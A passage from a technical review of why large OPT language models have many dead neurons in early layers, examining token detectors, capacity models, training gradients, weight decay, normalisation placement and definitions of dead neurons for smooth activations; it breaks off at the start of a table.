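Neurons dedicated to single patterns would explain why live neurons fire so rarely in early layers. Explaining dead neurons requires a further step that Voita and colleagues don't take, which is that once every useful pattern has its neuron, any further neurons have nothing left to detect. If an early layer had 10,000 patterns to detect, a layer as wide as those in OPT-2.7B (10,240 neurons) would have 240 neurons to spare, and one as wide as those in OPT-66B (36,864) would have nearly 27,000.

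### Neurons that detect single words

The best evidence for the argument is that many early neurons in the larger models respond to only a few words. Voita and colleagues counted how many different tokens it takes to account for 95% of the firings of each live neuron in the first half of each model. This number falls as models grow, and in the largest models one to five tokens are enough for a substantial proportion of these neurons.

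A neuron that fires only on "he" might still ignore most occurrences of "he". To find token detectors, which respond to a word whatever comes before it, the researchers applied a stricter test:

1. Pick the neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of firings.
2. For each one, collect the tokens that set it off at least 95% of the times they occur.
3. Keep the neuron if the collected tokens together account for at least 95% of its firings.

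Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times, 970 of them on four spellings of "weather". If each spelling activates it 97% of the time, the neuron passes the test. Another neuron also fires 1,000 times, always on "he", but "he" occurs 5,000 times in the sample. This neuron fails because it fires on only a fifth of those occurrences, so its firing also depends on something else in the context.

OPT-66B has 5,351 token detectors by this test, and smaller models have fewer. Most of them respond to variants of one word. One neuron in layer 10 fires on seven tokens related to "school", including "schooling" and the fragment "chool". Its output makes "district", "girl" and "boy" more likely as the next token and "school" itself less likely. More than 80% of the detectors make their own trigger tokens less likely in this way.

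A model needs to remove the current word from the running vector only about once, so it makes sense that successive layers detect mostly different tokens. Each layer of OPT-66B has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000, which takes at least seven layers. Voita and colleagues compare the layers to an ensemble that divides the vocabulary among its members. In OPT-13B and larger models, detectors are already common in the first layer, whereas in smaller models their number rises and then falls with depth.

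Some of the growth in detectors could be an artefact. Voita and colleagues mention no minimum number of firings, and a neuron that fired only once, on a token that occurred only once in the sample, would pass all three steps. Neurons fire more rarely in larger OPT models, so such flukes should be more common there.

### How long is the list?

For single tokens, a rough estimate from the detectors supports the claim that simple patterns are few. In OPT-66B, 5,351 detectors cover more than 10,000 tokens, or about two tokens each. At that rate, about 27,000 neurons would cover the whole vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, fewer than the 36,864 neurons in a single layer of the model.

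OPT-66B has detectors for only about a fifth of its vocabulary, yet some of its early layers have more than 25,000 dead neurons. This is hard to explain if the neurons are dead because there were no tokens left to detect, since most tokens should then already have a detector. Perhaps many of the remaining tokens do have one that the test missed, since rare tokens hardly occur in a sample of 5 million. Or perhaps most tokens don't need one, because the embedding already identifies them.

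Token detectors are also a small share of the live neurons in early layers. They make up 0.2% of the model's neurons. Even if all of them were in the first 32 layers, those layers would average 167 each, while a layer with 70% dead neurons still has about 11,000 live ones. The other live neurons may well respond to simple patterns too, but the count of token detectors doesn't measure that.

Some neurons respond to sequences of three tokens, or trigrams. Voita and colleagues searched for these trigram detectors, allowing up to 50 trigrams per neuron, and found that the number of trigrams with a detector jumps at OPT-30B. They take the jump as a sign that larger models represent new families of features. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion trigrams. Most never occur in real text, but the ones that do would still outnumber the neurons in any layer. If trigrams count as simple patterns,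 even the largest models cannot have run out of simple patterns to detect.

A neuron for a rare trigram may plausibly improve predictions so little that the model can do without it, but this changes the argument. The limit would then be how much the next pattern improves predictions. Because that benefit declines gradually, the number of live neurons would keep rising slowly with width instead of stopping when the list of patterns runs out.

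### Does the number of live neurons level off?

If early layers need a fixed number of neurons, K, then a layer of W neurons has a dead fraction of

D = 1 − K / W

whenever W is larger than K, and zero otherwise. The number of live neurons rises with width until it reaches K and then stays there.

The test has to start from OPT-66B, where a layer with 70% dead neurons has 11,059 live ones. The table shows what the other OPT models would look like if a layer needed 11,059 live neurons at every model size.

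| Model | Neurons per MLP | Dead fraction if 11,059 neurons are enough |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 3,072 | 0% |
| OPT-1.3B | 8,192 | 0% |
| OPT-2.7B | 10,240 | 0% |
| OPT-6.7B | 16,384 | 32.5% |
| OPT-13B | 20,480 | 46.0% |
| OPT-30B | 28,672 | 61.4% |
| OPT-66B | 36,864 | 70% (starting point) |
| OPT-175B | 49,152 | 77.5% |

These predictions are for the early layers with the largest share of dead neurons, and they are on the low side because "more than 70%" dead means fewer than 11,059 live neurons. If the layers need fewer neurons than that, every predicted dead fraction would be higher.

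The zeros at the top of the table are probably wrong. Voita and colleagues single out OPT-350M for having no dead neurons, which implies that the other models, including OPT-125M, have at least a few. Yet a layer of 3,072 neurons has none to spare if it needs 11,000. OPT-350M also has wider MLPs than OPT-125M, so it should have at least as many spare neurons. It differs from the other models in the position of its layer normalisation, which has no obvious connection with the number of patterns in English. Something besides spare width must therefore determine whether neurons die, at least in the small models.

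The prediction does better in the middle of the table. By Singh and Sajjad's count, 23% of the neurons in the first layer of OPT-6.7B are dead, which leaves about 12,600 live. That is slightly more than in the layers of OPT-66B with the most dead neurons, which are more than twice as wide, so the number of live neurons may have stopped growing. But this is weak evidence, because it compares a first layer with layers picked for having the most dead neurons, and the two counts used different text.

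A model with more layers might also need fewer live neurons in each, because the layers divide the vocabulary among them. It would therefore be fairer to compare the total number of live neurons in the early half of each model. That half has 1.18 million neurons in OPT-66B and 262,000 in OPT-6.7B, so if both models needed the same number of live neurons there, nearly all of OPT-66B's additional neurons should be dead.

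### Evidence from models trained at several widths

If the number of live neurons grows with width W as W^a, then a is 0 when a layer needs the same number of neurons at any width, and 1 when the share of live neurons stays constant.

Korznikov and colleagues studied small models that keep only the largest activations on each token. These models had about 7,900 live neurons at a width of 8,192 and 13,800 at 16,384, which gives a = 0.8, with no sign of levelling off. But the wider model also kept twice as many neurons active per token, which gives more neurons a chance to fire.

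The retraining test in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* is even less consistent with a fixed need. When Wild and Anderson cut the first layer from 32,768 neurons to 7,455 and retrained the model, the layer's live count fell from 7,455 to 1,364. This gives a = 1.15, whereas a was below 1 in the runs where they changed the width of every layer together. The results may differ because the retrained model's layers were cut unevenly. The first layer kept 23% of its original width, while the others kept between 69% and 98%.

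Newer models have few exact zeros, but it is still possible to measure how many neurons they need on each token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, did this for 23 open models by keeping only the most strongly activated neurons on each token and letting the prediction error rise by 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. The total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed grows roughly as the total raised to the power 0.84. The number needed also rises with model size in the other three families of non-mixture models, by between 1.4-fold and sixfold.

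This measures how many neurons the whole model uses per token, and a larger model could use more without using more in its first few layers. Even so, none of the measured exponents is close to zero. The results fit a weaker version of the explanation, in which extra neurons become less and less useful, better than one in which the number needed stays fixed.

### Why idle neurons look wasteful

Much research on neurons assumes the opposite, that networks have too few. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea, known as superposition, to the observation that one neuron often responds to apparently unrelated things. If a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, it has to store each concept as a pattern over several neurons, and the patterns interfere with one another.

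On that view, moving even one concept onto a dead neuron would reduce the interference among the other concepts. A network that is short of neurons should therefore not have 25,000 dead ones in a single layer, unless training cannot put them to use.

Voita and colleagues can answer that the shortage of neurons begins only in later layers. Their fifth premise amounts to superposition in the upper half of the network and spare neurons in the lower half. This would reconcile the two ideas if early layers really have few concepts, but trigrams put that in doubt.

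### Neurons that recur from model to model

The matched neurons in the June 2026 study by Dravid and colleagues, who call them Rosetta neurons, bear on both ideas, because they show how the number of clearly specialised neurons changes with size. The search compares two models of similar size:

1. Run the same text through both models.
2. Line up their activations. The models split text into different tokens, so the comparison uses the stretches of text whose boundaries the two have in common.
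3. Compute the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
4. Keep a pair if each neuron is the other's best match.

The researchers did this for pairs from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with models ranging from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The number of matches grows as the neuron count raised to a power of 0.5 to 0.7, and the fits are very close. Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the number of matches by 1.4 to 1.6, so their share of all neurons shrinks by a fifth to nearly a third.

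The matches don't come from the search procedure itself. Untrained networks produced few matches, and the number showed no trend with size. When the researchers shuffled one model's text positions, only 20 to 100 matches remained at any size.

Matched neurons also become more selective as models grow. Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and measured how strongly the similarities concentrate on a few tokens. That concentration rises with model size among matched neurons and stays near zero among the others.

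To explain this, they treat training as a division of limited capacity. Features have a rank r, and the value of the feature at rank r falls as r^(−β), with β above 1. Each feature gets an isolation score sᵣ, which is high when one neuron responds to it and to little else. With N neurons, the network chooses the scores to maximise

Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where wᵣ is the feature's value and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean neuron cleaner brings diminishing returns. The solution is

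sᵣ = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

for features up to rank r₀, and zero for the rest, which share neurons. The cut-off r₀ grows as N^(1/β). With β = 2 and κ = 1, a network of 10,000 neurons gives some isolation to the top 101 features, and one of 40,000 neurons to the top 201. The score of the tenth feature rises from 101 to 403. Quadrupling the neurons thus doubles the number of isolated features and makes each of them cleaner, while their share of the neurons halves.

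This agrees with Voita and colleagues that larger models have more neurons dedicated to single patterns. The two accounts differ on the remaining neurons, which in this model are still in use because they carry mixtures of many less valuable features. The studies also disagree somewhat on location. Matched neurons appeared at many depths, with no consistent distribution across model sizes, although Pythia-6.9B had a concentration in its early layers.

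### What the matching does with dead neurons

Dravid and colleagues do not discuss dead neurons. A dead neuron cannot match anything, but the neuron count on the horizontal axis still includes it. Dead neurons in the larger OPT models therefore lower the share of matches and flatten the curve.

Dead neurons probably have only a small effect on the exponent. The neuron count rises 37-fold from OPT-125M to OPT-30B. If no neurons were dead in OPT-125M and 20% were dead in OPT-30B, counting only live neurons would raise an exponent of 0.6 to about 0.64. For dead neurons to explain the whole gap between 0.6 and 1, about three quarters of the neurons in OPT-30B would have to be dead, which is impossible if every neuron in the second half of the network is alive.

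Dead neurons may also affect the selectivity results for OPT, because a neuron has output weights even if it never fires. A neuron that died early, with weights still close to random, would score near zero and lower the average for the unmatched group. Unmatched neurons in Pythia also score low, and that family uses GELU, so dead neurons can't be the only reason for the low scores.

The capacity model gives a rough estimate of how dead neurons reduce the number of features a network can isolate well. The model's capacity budget comes from the total variation of the neurons' outputs. A dead neuron contributes none, so the budget should shrink in proportion to the number of live neurons. With 1/β = 0.6, losing 20% of the neurons would cut the number of well-isolated features by about 13%. A network that divided its capacity as well as the model assumes would avoid that loss. Either OPT's training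 fell short of this ideal, or its early layers already had enough neurons.

### If neurons are cleaner than superposition implies

Several studies from late 2026 dispute that networks pack unrelated concepts into their neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in a Qwen model have either a single role or a clearly dominant one. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. If networks have enough neurons, idle ones seem less wasteful.

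However, this doesn't explain why the extra neurons would stay idle. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes training versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small version, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while in a larger one, separate neurons respond to particular cars. If early layers of language models behaved the same way, a wider layer would divide its patterns more finely, and its additional neurons would fire rarely instead of never. Voita and colleagues similarly allow that some silent neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their sample.

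The most direct way to learn whether dead neurons could have been useful would be to revive them. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* reports repairs that revived dead neurons but hardly changed the model's performance, as one would expect if those neurons had little to add, though Cetin and colleagues see a preliminary sign that saving neurons can help. This is only partial evidence about OPT, because the penalty on activity kept limiting the neurons after they were revived. Nobody appears to have revived the dead neurons of an OPT model and continued its training to see whether they become useful.

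## Does training push neurons into never firing?

A surplus of neurons in OPT's early layers would not by itself explain why so many of them never fire, because a neuron with nothing useful to detect could still fire at random. Something in training has to switch the silent neurons off. Li and colleagues proved that in a newly initialised network the training signal lowers the activity of firing neurons on average, whatever the training data.

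### The gradient on a firing neuron

The theorem concerns a network that ends in a layer of ReLU neurons followed by one set of output weights. With pⱼ for the pre-activation of neuron j and vⱼ for its output weights, the network's prediction is

f = Σⱼ ReLU(pⱼ) vⱼ

Suppose training minimises the squared error ½‖f − y‖², where y is the correct answer. The gradient on pᵢ is the rate at which the error grows when pᵢ grows. Raising pᵢ moves the prediction along vᵢ, so for a neuron that fires the gradient is

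(f − y) · vᵢ = pᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σ ReLU(pⱼ) (vⱼ · vᵢ) − y · vᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other neurons. Before training, the output weights are random numbers with mean zero. Now take the average over all the values that these weights could have had. The middle term vanishes, because two unrelated random vectors have an average dot product of zero. The last term vanishes too, because the correct answer does not depend on the random weights. With E for the average, what remains is

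E[gradient on pᵢ] = pᵢ E‖vᵢ‖²

Both factors are positive for a firing neuron. Gradient descent moves every quantity against its gradient, so it lowers pᵢ.

An untrained neuron adds a vector with a random direction to the prediction. The vector is as likely to point away from the correct answer as towards it, so its direction doesn't help on average, but its length adds to the error. Reducing the neuron's activation therefore reduces the error.

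For example, suppose the prediction is a single number, the correct answer is 1, and the neuron's pre-activation is 2. No other neuron fires, and the output weight is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance. With 0.5, the prediction is 1 and the gradient is 0. With −0.5, the prediction is −1 and the gradient is (−1 − 1) × (−0.5) = 1. The average gradient is 0.5, which matches the formula's 2 × 0.25.

Li and colleagues prove that the gradient is also positive on average for cross-entropy, the error measure that language models use. That gradient multiplies each output weight by the probability the model gives to the corresponding answer. A firing neuron raises the probabilities of answers for which its output weights are positive, so those weights count for more than its negative ones.

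### What the theorem leaves open

The proof holds only at the start of training. After the first updates, the output weights depend on the correct answers, and the term y · vᵢ no longer averages zero. A neuron whose output weights now push the output toward the correct answer can get a gradient that makes it fire more. In T5, the share of neurons firing kept falling for some time and then stayed low, but the theorem cannot explain why.

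Even at the start of training, individual neurons can be pushed up while the average push is downward. In a newly initialized MLP with four neurons per dimension of the residual stream, half of them firing, the term from the other neurons has a standard deviation about 1.4 times the downward push on a neuron of typical activity. On a given token, roughly one such neuron in four is therefore pushed up, even before the effect of the correct answer is included.

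The theorem also predicts that neurons become less active, not that they die. The downward push on a neuron's pre-activation for a token is proportional to the neuron's output on that token, so it fades as the output approaches zero. If each pre-activation could move separately, all of them would sink towards zero and none would have to cross it. But a neuron uses the same weights and bias for every token, so the push from one token can silence it on another. Suppose its pre-activations on three tokens are 3, 1 and 0.2. The first token pushes hardest, and if the bias falls by 0.3 as a result, the neuron stops firing on the third. Once the neuron fires only on the first token, with an output of 0.1, the push is a thirtieth of what it was at 3, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the neuron will stop firing there too.

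Nor does the number of neurons appear in the formula, because the contributions of the other neurons average to zero however many there are. Size can enter only through the length of vᵢ. Zhang and colleagues drew OPT's starting weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.006, which they divided by √(2L) for output layers, where L is the number of layers. If that includes the MLPs' output weights, and d is the length of the residual stream, then

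E‖vᵢ‖² = 0.006² × d / 2L

This is 2.25 times as large in OPT-66B as in OPT-125M. But Meta trained the models with AdamW, which divides each gradient by its usual size, so a gradient that is 2.25 times as large throughout leads to steps of about the same size. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect more dead neurons in larger models.

### Training on random data

Neurons could also become inactive because of something in the data. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. The standard training set was ImageNet-21k, with 14 million images in 21,000 classes. They replaced the model's GELU with ReLU so they could count zero activations, which lowered its accuracy only from 47.78% to 47.58%. Three experiments then each removed one possible cause of the inactivity.

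| Training data | What it removes | Neurons firing after training |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, up to 100% random labels | meaningful labels | under 10% in every layer |
| Images of random pixels | structure in the images | under 10% in every layer |
| An endless supply of new random images with random labels | the chance to memorise the training set | about 10% to 20% in the middle layers, fewer in the first four |

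All the shares are far below the roughly 50% of neurons that fire before training, so training can reduce firing without meaningful labels, natural images or a training set small enough to memorise. These conditions do affect the size of the reduction. With entirely random labels, for example, a smaller share of neurons fired in the early layers than with real labels, and a larger share fired in the later layers.

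These runs help answer whether spare neurons keep firing at random. Random pixels contain no patterns worth detecting, and the first four layers became sparser on them than on real images, so neurons with nothing to detect evidently tend to fire less. This is compatible with the idea of Voita and colleagues that OPT's early layers run out of simple patterns. But the experiments measured only how many neurons fire on a typical input, so it is unknown whether any neurons died.

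Li and colleagues ran an even simpler test, training networks with a single layer of 32 to 131,072 ReLU neurons on handwritten digits and on random data. With endless random data, accuracy stayed at the 10% expected from guessing, and the share of neurons firing was close to zero. There was nothing to learn, so any firing could only add noise to the prediction. On real digits, a smaller share fired in wider networks. The formula for the gradient at the start of training doesn't include this effect of width, so the effect must have another cause. Larger learning rates also left fewer neurons firing.

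In BERT, pre-activations drifted below zero with ReLU, GELU and sigmoid activations, but not with tanh, and the tanh network did not become sparse. This fits the theorem, because with the first three functions a neuron's output shrinks as its pre-activation falls, whereas a tanh neuron's output is smallest in magnitude when its pre-activation is zero.

The second experiment used ReZero, which multiplies each MLP's output by a number that starts at zero, so at first no gradient reaches the pre-activations and the push in the theorem is absent. Yet the layers near the output of a vision transformer ended up sparser with ReZero than without it. The push may have started later, once the multiplier had moved away from zero, but its initial strength evidently doesn't determine how sparse the trained model is.

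### Why a silent neuron stays silent

Whatever silences a neuron, ReLU makes the silence hard to reverse. Let gₜ be the gradient on the neuron's pre-activation pₜ at token t, xₜ the input to the neuron there, and hₜ the gradient on the MLP's output. If the neuron fires, the token contributes

- gₜ xₜ to the gradient of its input weights,
- gₜ to the gradient of its bias,
- pₜ hₜ to the gradient of its output weights.

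When a neuron is silent on a token, that token contributes nothing to the gradients of the neuron's weights. A neuron that never fires therefore gets no correction from the gradient, even to its output weights.

Apart from weight decay, only a change in its input can then revive the neuron. The input can change through updates to earlier parts of the model or to the LayerNorm in front of the MLP, whose gain and shift still receive gradients from the live neurons in the same layer. These updates are not directed at reviving the dead neuron, so it revives only by chance.

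Adam can push a neuron that has stopped firing even further from firing, because it updates weights using a running average of past gradients, which shrinks gradually after the gradients drop to zero. OPT's decay rates are 0.9 for this average and 0.95 for the average of squared gradients. If the gradients were steady before they stopped, the kth update after the last gradient is about 0.92ᵏ times the learning rate. These updates move each weight by a total of about 12 times the learning rate.

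Adam also lets a neuron with small but steady gradients take full-sized steps, but Muon does not. Muon takes the matrix of averaged gradients, with one row per neuron, and equalises the strength of its main directions. *Aurora* proves that if a row has length ε and the weakest direction of the matrix has strength σ, then that row of the update has a length of at most ε/σ. Neurons can get stuck this way even in models with smooth activations, which lack ReLU's exact zero. This can't be what happened in OPT, which predates Muon.

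### Weight decay and the bias

AdamW also shrinks each weight directly, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay (0.1 in OPT). OPT's training code builds on Meta's fairseq toolkit, whose optimiser applies this shrinkage even when the gradient is zero, so a dead neuron's weights keep shrinking.

The effect on the neuron depends on whether decay also shrinks its bias. If the weights and the bias both shrink by a factor c, the pre-activation on any input goes from w · x + b to c(w · x + b). Its sign stays the same, so decay neither revives the neuron nor makes it harder to revive.

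If the weights shrink but the bias b stays fixed, the pre-activation approaches b on every token. A neuron with a negative bias eventually becomes unreachable, because no normalised input can outweigh the bias. If the bias is positive, a silent neuron starts firing again, because only its weights were keeping the pre-activation below zero. Negative biases are probably more common among dead neurons, because OPT's biases start at zero and the push in the theorem lowers them.

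It isn't clear which case applies to OPT. Developers often exempt biases from weight decay, but Zhang and colleagues give only a single value, 0.1, and refer readers to the released code for details. The fairseq optimiser skips decay for any group of parameters whose decay is set to zero, so Meta's team could have exempted biases, but this doesn't show that they did.

The released weights could help settle this. If biases were exempt from weight decay, neurons that died early in the smaller models should have tiny input weights but biases of ordinary size. If not, both should be tiny.

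### Same text, different training

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022), a study of saved intermediate versions of six OPT sizes, reports that all sizes trained on the same 180 billion tokens. Each model processed 300 billion tokens in total, so it read part of the text more than once. Differences in the training text therefore can't explain why larger OPT models have more dead neurons.

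However, the same amount of text means very different amounts of training. OPT-125M processed 2,400 tokens per parameter, while OPT-66B processed fewer than five. The number of updates also differs, because Meta used larger batches for most of the larger models. Xia and colleagues list 600,000 steps for OPT-125M but only 75,000 for OPT-13B and OPT-30B.

The table shows how far one training step can shift a pre-activation. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most, and the normalised input has d entries of typical size 1, so the shift can be up to about η × d. The last column shows what share of their initial size a neuron's input weights would keep if the neuron were dead from the start of training. This share is calculated from a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that falls steadily to 10% of its peak, averaging 55% of the peak. For OPT-350M, OPT-2.7B and OPT-66B,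 the number of steps is 300 billion tokens divided by the batch size.

| Model | Steps | Peak learning rate | Largest shift in one step | Weights left in a dead neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 600,000 | 0.0006 | 0.46 | practically 0% |
| OPT-350M | 600,000 | 0.0003 | 0.31 | 0.005% |
| OPT-1.3B | 300,000 | 0.0002 | 0.41 | 4% |
| OPT-2.7B | 300,000 | 0.00016 | 0.41 | 7% |
| OPT-6.7B | 150,000 | 0.00012 | 0.49 | 37% |
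| OPT-13B | 75,000 | 0.0001 | 0.51 | 66% |
| OPT-30B | 75,000 | 0.0001 | 0.72 | 66% |
| OPT-66B | 150,000 | 0.00008 | 0.74 | 52% |

The largest models were trained with the lowest learning rates, but their input vectors are so long that one step could shift a pre-activation further in OPT-66B than in any smaller model. That might make it easier for training to stop neurons from firing. However, the initial spread of pre-activations is also about 3.5 times as wide in OPT-66B as in OPT-125M, and the largest possible shift is smaller relative to that spread. These figures are consistent with training silencing either a larger or a smaller share of neurons as model size increases.

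If biases were exempt from weight decay, it would affect how the share of dead neurons changes with model size. Dead neurons with positive biases would have started firing again in the small models, where the weights decay almost to zero, but might have stayed dead in the large ones. Larger models would then have more dead neurons even if their layers had the same needs, but only if such neurons are common.

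Other differences between the models may have reduced the number of dead neurons in the larger ones. In small models, a lower learning rate kept more first-layer neurons alive. Activation sparsity also takes longer to settle in larger models. OPT-66B had a lower learning rate and much less training for its size than OPT-125M, yet it has more dead neurons.

The role of training instability is less clear. Zhang and colleagues report that the prediction error repeatedly diverged while they trained OPT-175B. They responded by lowering the learning rate, restarting from earlier versions of the model and tightening the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3. In Ren and Liu's toy models, similar episodes coincide with jumps in the number of dead neurons. But Zhang and colleagues describe these problems only for OPT-175B, which Voita and colleagues did not examine.

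The saved versions that Xia and colleagues used would allow a fairer comparison. They include OPT-125M after 80,000 steps and OPT-30B after 70,000, so a researcher could count dead neurons in both after a similar number of updates.

### The OPT model without dead neurons

OPT-350M, the exception to the trend, is unusual in its live neurons too. Voita and colleagues found that they do not narrow down to a few trigger words as they do in the other models, although some respond to position. The other models apply layer normalisation (LN) before each attention part and each MLP, while OPT-350M applies it after:

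- before: x ← x + MLP(LN(x))
- after: x ← LN(x + MLP(x))

The MLP receives a normalised vector in both designs, because the attention part before it in the second design also ends in a normalisation. A limit on the input's length therefore can't explain the difference. But the second design rescales the residual stream itself after every part.

The position of the normalisation also affects the gradients. *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) reports that transformers with normalisation before each part have much larger gradients in their early layers than in later ones. This may not explain why OPT's dead neurons are also in the early layers, because Adam compensates for much of the difference in gradient size. *NormFormer* also adds its three extra normalisation steps per layer to improve predictions, not to prevent dead neurons.

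*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests more directly how normalisation affects unused neurons, in small networks that generalise long after memorising their training examples. With layer normalisation on the first hidden layer, the trained networks used about 26 neurons at widths of 64, 256 and 1,024. Without it, they used 61, 175 and 305 at the same widths. The share of nearly unused neurons rose with width in both cases, from 59% to 97% with normalisation and from 5% to 70% without.

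The cause was the learned gain that comes with layer normalisation, not the normalisation itself. Networks with only the gain and a learned bias had just as many nearly unused neurons, 231. Each neuron in these small networks has its own gain, whereas OPT's gains apply to the entries of the residual stream, and all the neurons of an MLP share them. The result shows that a seemingly minor part of the design can decide how many neurons a network uses, but not that the gain is responsible in OPT.

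Large starting weights are another possible cause of dead neurons. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) reports that large starting weights in the first layer make wide, fully connected networks unstable under plain gradient descent, and that stability returns because most of the neurons go silent. With normalisation after every layer and Adam as the optimiser, the scale of the starting weights hardly affected activation sparsity. OPT has normalisation and was trained with a version of Adam, so its starting weights are a less likely cause of its dead neurons, if the result carries over to transformers. But for models trained with Muon, *Aurora* suggests, without testing it, that the share of dead neurons depends strongly on both the scale of the starting weights and model size.

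None of these experiments changes the position of the normalisation in a language model and then counts the dead neurons. OPT-350M is a single training run, and the table above shows that it also had the smallest possible shift per step of all the OPT models. Training two models of its size that differ only in the position of the normalisation would separate the effect of that position from the effect of the shift per step. This would take a modest amount of compute by current standards, and Voita and colleagues already trained two 125-million-parameter models on 3 billion tokens of web text for their study of positional neurons.

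## Do other model families show the same pattern?

OPT is the only family of full-scale language models with dead-neuron counts at many sizes. Other families have counts at only one or two sizes, and those counts disagree. About a fifth of first-layer neurons are dead in Microsoft's Phi-2, similar to OPT-6.7B, while the tested layers of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 have almost none. The models differ, but so do the counting methods, because most of these models use smooth activations.

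### Outputs that are small but not zero

The three common activation functions all multiply the pre-activation z by a factor between 0 and 1:

- ReLU(z) = z × (1 if z > 0, otherwise 0)
- GELU(z) = z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z
- SiLU(z) = z × 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When z is large and positive, all three factors are close to 1. When z is negative, the factors of GELU and SiLU shrink towards zero without reaching it, so as z decreases, the output dips below zero and then rises back towards it. GELU has a minimum of about −0.17 at z ≈ −0.75, and SiLU has a minimum of about −0.28 at z ≈ −1.28.

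| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.189 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.238 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −4 | 0 | −0.0001 | −0.072 |

For smooth activations, Singh and Sajjad call a neuron dead if its output stays between −0.1 and 0.1 on the whole dataset. GELU and SiLU outputs both fall outside this range when the pre-activation z is above 0.18. GELU outputs also fall outside it when z is between −1.5 and −0.25, and SiLU outputs when z is between −3.5 and −0.22. A neuron whose pre-activation always lies between −3 and −2 is therefore dead with ReLU or GELU but live with SiLU.

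The rule can also count a useless neuron as live. For example, a SiLU neuron with a pre-activation of about −1.28 on every token outputs about −0.28 each time. It therefore adds the same vector to every token, which a bias could also do. A rule based on how much the output varies would class this neuron as dead.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) counts a neuron in an image model as dead if its highest activation on the test images is below 0.01. By this rule, a GELU neuron whose output varies between −0.17 and 0 counts as dead. In the vision transformer ViT-L/16, every neuron in the last block was dead. Two other models had 5.27% and 6.57% dead neurons in the layer tested, and the convolutional networks had none.

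The choice of threshold can greatly change how often even a very active neuron counts as firing. *Darkness Visible* (2026) ran 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2 Small and counted a neuron as firing if its output was more than 0.1 away from zero. One neuron in the last layer fired on 70.9% of tokens, but its output exceeded 1.0 on only 11.3%. Its outputs fall into two groups, one near 0.3 and one above 1.5. This neuron would be live at any reasonable threshold, but a neuron with only the lower group of outputs would be live at 0.1 and dead at 0.5.

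### Which number to test in a gated MLP

With gᵢ for the gate's input weights and uᵢ for those of the linear term, the output of neuron i in a gated SiLU model is

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

In a gated MLP, a ±0.1 threshold can classify a neuron differently depending on whether it is applied to the gate or to the product of the gate and the linear term. If the gate is 0.05 and the linear term is 40, the product is 2, so the neuron is inactive by the gate but active by the product. If the gate is −0.25 and the linear term is 0.01, the product is −0.0025, and the classifications are reversed. Singh and Sajjad measured the output of the activation function, which in a gated MLP is the gate.

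Testing the product also has a drawback, because its scale is arbitrary. Multiplying uᵢ by 10 and dividing the neuron's output weights by 10 makes the product ten times as large without changing the model's behaviour, so two models that behave identically could have different dead fractions.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined the products of the gate and the linear term in Gemma 3 4B, a gated model from Google. Their distribution peaks sharply at zero and has long tails on both sides, so a one-sided rule like the one for image models would miss strong negative outputs. In both tails the gate is usually positive and the linear term determines the sign, so a positive gate is a fair guide to whether a neuron is strongly active. *Soft Reasoning* (2025) counts a LLaMA neuron as active when its gate is above zero. This criterion is also the closest match to firing in a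 ReLU model, since a SiLU gate is positive exactly when its pre-activation is.

A neuron with a negative gate can still matter. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose pre-activations were distributed very differently from a bell curve, then set only the negative pre-activations of these neurons to zero. Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while Qwen3 8B required 5%. Doing it to 1% greatly reduced accuracy on grammar tests. When the researchers instead chose the neurons closest to a bell curve, they had to do this to between a fifth and a half of each layer to double perplexity.

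The experiment shows that some neurons are useful when their pre-activations are negative, but it doesn't show this for neurons whose pre-activations are always negative. Still, a smooth-activation neuron whose pre-activation is never positive can't be removed as safely as a dead ReLU neuron.

Measuring what a neuron contributes would be more informative. *ReLU² Wins* sets the smallest outputs in LLaMA to zero and reports a negligible effect on performance until more than 70% of the outputs are set to zero. The CETT measure of Luo and colleagues similarly ranks neurons by the length of the vector each one adds to the MLP's output. That length doesn't change if uᵢ grows and the output weights shrink to match. One could call a neuron dead if its contribution falls below a cut-off on every token, but nobody appears to have published dead fractions by this definition.

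### Five families, three layers each

Singh and Sajjad tested whether quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, creates dead neurons. They examined the first, middle and last layers of six models from five families, using the same five datasets as for OPT-6.7B. The table shows the percentage of dead neurons at 16-bit precision.

| Model | Activation | Gated | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
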